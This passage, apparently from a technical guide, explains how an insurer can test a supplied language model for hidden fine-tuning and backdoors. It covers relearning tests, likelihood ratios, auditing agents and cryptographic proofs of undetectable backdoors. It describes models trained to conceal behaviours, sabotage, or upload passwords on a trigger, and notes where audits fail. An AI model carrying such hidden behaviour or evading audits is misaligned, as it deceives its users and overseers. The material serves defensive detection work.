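3. Every few steps, have another language model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with several values of $p$, including 100%.
5. Do the same with control models, or with other behaviours that the suspect is unlikely to have.

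The main result is the final score with a share $p$ of the weights free, divided by the final score with all of them free:

$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_{100\%}}$$

Suppose the suspect scores 60 when 10% of its weights can be trained and 80 when all of them can, while a control scores 12 and 80. Then $R$ is 0.75 for the suspect and 0.15 for the control. The number of trainable weights must be limited because both models learn the behaviour when all of them can change, and the difference disappears. If too few can change, though, neither model learns anything.

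Most of the five altered versions of Qwen3-8B were easiest to tell apart from their controls when 3% to 10% of the weights were free to change. The version that leaves tasks unfinished needed 10% to 50%. Kane and colleagues also tried the test without controls, training each altered model on all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights free to change, four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but not the other four behaviours. The model that leaves tasks unfinished was again the exception.

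A harder trial used seven models from AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained not to confess their behaviours. The examples in this trial were only related to each model's hidden behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks. All seven models still learned faster than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the weights were free to change. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models that already displayed their hidden behaviour clearly, so models with subtler behaviour might not stand out as well.

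The test also detected a tendency that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27B sometimes expresses apparent distress in long conversations. With 15% to 25% of the adapter weights free, it showed about as much distress as with all of them free, but comparable Qwen and OLMo models did not. Gemma also needed fewer free weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence.

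To follow up its suspicion about shell scripts, the insurer would write examples of an assistant uploading files without being asked, then train the suspect model and its clean controls on them. The examples would use fake passwords and no network connection. Runs on the 8-billion-parameter models averaged about 18 minutes on one high-end GPU. Testing a suspect and five controls with four values of $p$ and three seeds would take 72 runs, or about 21 hours.

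A model can learn the behaviour quickly without having been tampered with. Since related examples were enough to separate the AuditBench models, a model openly trained on computer commands might also learn to upload files faster than the insurer's controls. To rule that out, the insurer would need a control with similar harmless training. Kane and colleagues also did not test models that had received training meant to erase the behaviour. If savings work in language models as they do in speech models, such a model might relearn the behaviour quickly even though its backdoor no longer works. The test also doesn't reveal the trigger, so the insurer would still have to find out whether anything in normal use sets the behaviour off.

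## Combining the findings into a verdict

By now the insurer may have a small drop in one benchmark score, a perplexity shift in one domain, a change in calibration and an unusually large weight difference. The examiner must then judge how strongly these results together suggest tampering.

### Likelihood ratios

The strength of a result depends on how much more often altered models produce it than clean ones. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has an undisclosed alteration, divided by its probability if the model is clean. If a perplexity test flags 60% of altered models and 5% of clean ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 12. With $E$ for the result, Bayes' rule gives

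$$\frac{P(\text{altered} \mid E)}{P(\text{clean} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{altered})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{altered})}{P(E \mid \text{clean})}$$

If one model in 100 from this kind of supplier is altered, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by 12, giving 12 to 99, a probability of 11%. If the test doesn't flag the model, the odds are instead multiplied by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, so they fall by more than half. An examiner who reports only the tests that flagged something will therefore overstate the evidence that the model was altered.

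If two results are independent, the examiner can multiply their ratios. Two flags with a ratio of 12 each would give 144, and the probability of an alteration would rise to 59%. But perplexity, calibration and benchmark scores all respond to the same training. A clean model that the supplier trained at a high learning rate may differ from the controls on all three. The second ratio has to take the first result into account:

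$$LR(E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(E_1 \mid \text{altered})}{P(E_1 \mid \text{clean})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{altered})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{clean})}$$

Suppose that, among models the perplexity test flagged, the calibration test also flags 80% of the altered ones and 50% of the clean ones. The second flag then multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.6, which brings the combined ratio to 19 and the probability that the model was altered to 16%. Treating the two tests as independent would give a ratio of 144 and a probability of 59%.

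To estimate these figures, the examiner needs enough clean models to count how often the tests flag the same ones. With only a few such controls, it is safer to base the verdict on the strongest result and use the others to describe the change. Evidence from a different kind of source adds more, as the billing records did for the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick.

Results that the examiner picks out after seeing the data are much weaker evidence of a change. If the model hasn't changed, twenty independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the likelihood ratio for "at least one test was significant" is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. The examiner can still follow up an odd result by writing down one prediction and testing it on new data.

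A test's stated false positive rate may also be wrong. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a provider that profits from longer answers and secretly fine-tunes its model to give them. An auditor who knows this incentive trains a similar model and uses it to compute likelihood ratios for the provider's replies, adding replies until the evidence is strong enough. With a planned false positive rate of 5%, the auditor's test flagged the honest model 1% to 6% of the time, but tests that covered a grid of possible alterations flagged it 8% to 20% of the time. If a test's true rate is 20% instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a flag is a quarter of what the examiner thinks it is.

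### An AI auditor with the training data

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent weigh the evidence. Their approach is meant for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch harmful jobs before the models go into use. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10.

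The team built eight harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI models. Two stopped refusing requests when given a particular system prompt, and two answered harmful requests written in a secret code. Two were trained on insecure code, which in one case appeared only with a trigger. One was trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model, and the last on data that were 99% harmless. The five benign fine-tunes covered general instructions, helpful answers, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

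| What the agent could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness benchmark alone | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

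The benchmark alone missed most of the harmful models because many of them misbehave only when prompted in a particular way. An agent that had read the training data could learn the code or find the trigger and use it in its questions. The insurer doesn't have the training data, so the first two rows better match its situation, and it has a strong reason to ask for the data.

The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks. It is the best result from nine sets of tools, chosen after the results were in. It also depends on a single audit. With all tools, one of the 100 audits of benign models reached the threshold score of 9, and raising the threshold to exclude that audit cuts detection to 6.2%.

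Some of the high scores for benign models had a real basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. The agent also treated the protein data as false medical information. Egler and colleagues point out that a capable auditor can get harmful answers from a benign model too. A high risk score may therefore mean that a model has become less safe, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the change.

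Combining several audits improved detection. In one version, an agent read ten earlier audits of the same model, investigated further and gave a final score. Using only the training data and the models' answers to its questions, it detected 49.4% of the harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with these tools cost about a dollar, so most buyers can afford ten.

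Newer auditors have done better, but in tests with fewer clean models or different alterations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. Those three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, and a method that wrongly flags half of all clean models would clear both benign ones a quarter of the time. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5, given the training data to read, flagged two of Egler's attacks at least 98% of the time but never flagged a newer kind of dataset. In the audits of weight files described earlier, a flag from GPT-6 Astra had a likelihood ratio of about 75, but only for one family of edits.

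An examiner without the training data can also automate the comparison with the base model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the base and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities and replies over a fixed list of tasks, to find tasks on which the fine-tuned model gives biased content. In tests on more than 200 models, it raised few false alarms on clean ones. Its false alarms included words that a model had picked up from its legitimate training tasks. The method cannot distinguish such words from planted content unless the examiner knows what those tasks were.

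### Base rates

Even a good test will flag more clean models than altered ones if altered ones are rare. The auditor with all its tools detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. If one model in 1,000 is altered, then out of 100,000 models it would flag about 56 of the 100 altered ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 5% of those 1,055 flags would be right. If one model in ten is altered, about 86% of the flags would be right.

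The actual false positive rate could be several times higher than 1%. One flag in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, and these audits were not independent, because they covered only five benign models. If one in five legitimate fine-tunes were of a kind the auditor usually flags, a sample of five would still include none of them about a third of the time. The table shows how likely a flagged model is to have been altered under different assumptions.

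| Share of models altered | All tools, 1% false positives | All tools, if the true rate is 5% | Benchmark alone, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 10% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 56% | 68% |

The examiner rarely knows which row applies. Nearly half the endpoints at the shadow APIs described earlier failed an identity check, so a customer of such a reseller could reasonably start from high odds of a change. A company that screens thousands of popular downloads should start from much lower odds. The examiner can report the likelihood ratio and the resulting probability for two or three base rates, so that readers can apply their own base rate.

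Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game that, like AuditBench, can't measure false positives. Three of the game's four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but they knew there was one to find.

### What a clean result leaves open

If one model in ten is altered and an audit detects 56.2% of altered models, a model that passes still has a 4.7% chance of being altered. This estimate assumes that the alterations resemble the eight in the study. Some other kinds would go undetected no matter how many questions the auditor asked.

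In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a mechanism that reads part of each application as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, it overrides the model and approves the loan. Anyone with the secret key can get an application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

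Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered model and the original give different answers, even if it can query both. The two models will also score the same on any benchmark, because their answers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and writing such a test question without the key would require forging one.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption, although nobody has proved it. The construction is not designed to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights. An examiner with the files might therefore see that the supplier added something, and a failed hash check would expose a change to a model sold as an exact copy. But even with the weights, no efficient method could produce an input that triggers the mechanism.

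A separate proof in the same paper covers examiners who have the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. A supplier can plant a backdoor in these networks by tampering only with the random numbers, and no efficient test can detect it, even with all the weights and the training data. For one type of network, this depends on certain lattice problems being hard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured ones. The backdoor proof relies on general lattices, so the new attack doesn't appear to weaken it.

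Neither proof shows that such backdoors are common or that an ordinary language model contains one. Later work has extended the second result, but with restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this technique is far from practical and that even the honest models in the 2024 paper must contain scrambled circuits. They hide backdoors in deep networks so well that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell altered networks from clean ones. Their networks need a random, untrained first layer and tight limits on how much the other layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

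Other replies favour the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, which mark when the model should misbehave. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither did better than guessing.

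This argument assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, but the insurer has none. In another of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search method found enough examples using only the altered model, for triggers that required up to eight phrases to appear together. But the search started from the exact sentence the backdoor produces, which the insurer wouldn't know either.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without looking for them. For example, if a program for adding numbers is wrong on 15% of inputs, the user can split each sum at random into other sums, combine the program's answers, and take the most common result over many tries. The attacker can't predict which sums the program will receive. The method works when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, but nobody has identified such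 a pattern for the insurer's claims letters.

None of these methods can establish that a model is free of backdoors. If the tests find no sign of tampering, the verdict should be worded as "no sign of tampering in these tests" and should list the tests, the kinds of alteration they covered and the smallest change they could have detected.

### From suspicion to written finding

The following invented case begins with the insurer's earlier perplexity comparison, in which the suspect model's perplexity on shell scripts was 20% lower than the clean control's. Nobody had predicted this, so the examiner treats it as a lead. Before contacting the supplier, the examiner saves dated copies of the model's page and the contract, records a hash of every file, and checks the reference model against the hashes its developer published.

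The supplier says it used rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices and trained only on insurance documents. The examiner trains 19 clean controls on similar documents, with different seeds and a range of learning rates. The examiner then collects 300 new scripts and writes down one prediction, that the suspect's perplexity on them will be lower than every control's. The suspect's perplexity is 18% below the controls' average, and every control is within 4% of that average. A clean model trained like the controls would have the lowest perplexity of the twenty models only one time in twenty.

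The weights provide a separate check on the supplier's account. The attention matrices have changed as described, but the feed-forward matrices, which make up much of the rest of each layer, have changed too, and rounding can't explain that. The supplier may have described its settings wrongly, so the examiner trains five more controls with the feed-forward matrices included. Their perplexity on scripts doesn't drop, but it drops by 14% to 22% in another five controls trained on insurance documents and a public collection of shell scripts.

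The shift is now about 20 times as likely if the supplier's data included commands as it is if the data contained only insurance documents. But harmless commands would be about as likely to produce the shift as malicious ones, so the likelihood ratio between malicious and harmless commands is close to 1.

More worryingly, one of the suspect's top 100 completions from perplexity differencing is about uploading saved passwords to a server, and none of the 29 controls' lists contains anything similar. The examiner then gives the suspect 3,000 claims tasks on an isolated machine with fake passwords, varying the date, language and customer. It never tries to upload anything. If the tasks are independent, it would probably try in fewer than 0.1% of tasks under those conditions.

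The written finding answers the questions of change, disclosure and harm separately.

| Question | Finding | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model change beyond the declared training? | Yes | Changed feed-forward matrices; lower perplexity on new scripts than all 19 controls | What the additional data were |
| Did the supplier disclose the change? | No, according to the page, the contract and its reply | Dated copies of all three | Whether it told anyone else at the insurer |
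| Is the change harmful? | Not shown | One completion about passwords; no uploads in 3,000 tasks | Behaviour under untested conditions |

The finding also lists the innocent explanations that the examiner tested. The hashes rule out a wrong or altered copy of the reference. Identical prompts, templates and hardware, along with a null test, rule out differences in how the models ran. The controls make ordinary variation between training runs an unlikely cause, and the additional controls make misdescribed settings unlikely too. The examiner has not excluded a harmless batch of programming data, a contractor's mistake, or a starting point that someone else had already fine-tuned.

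The supplier's records could settle most of these points. The insurer should ask for:

- the training data, or at least a list of the datasets with their hashes and sources
- the exact file that training started from, and where the supplier got it
- the training code, settings and logs, including the random seeds and how the supplier generated them
- the original LoRA files and any signed checkpoints
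- the names of contractors who handled the data or the weights
- the supplier's own test results and any record of known problems

The list includes the random seeds because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a supplier could prove it ran the agreed training on the agreed data and still have planted a backdoor through the randomness. A seed the supplier chose freely is therefore weaker evidence than one the insurer provided.

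If the data include a general programming collection, the insurer can train a new control on them. If that control shows the same shift and writes about uploading passwords, the data probably explain both, and the insurer can search them for the source of the sentence. If it shows only the shift, the sentence still needs an explanation. Until then, the insurer has good reason to keep the assistant away from real passwords and command-line tools. The finding applies only to the files with the recorded hashes, so a new version from the supplier needs a new examination.
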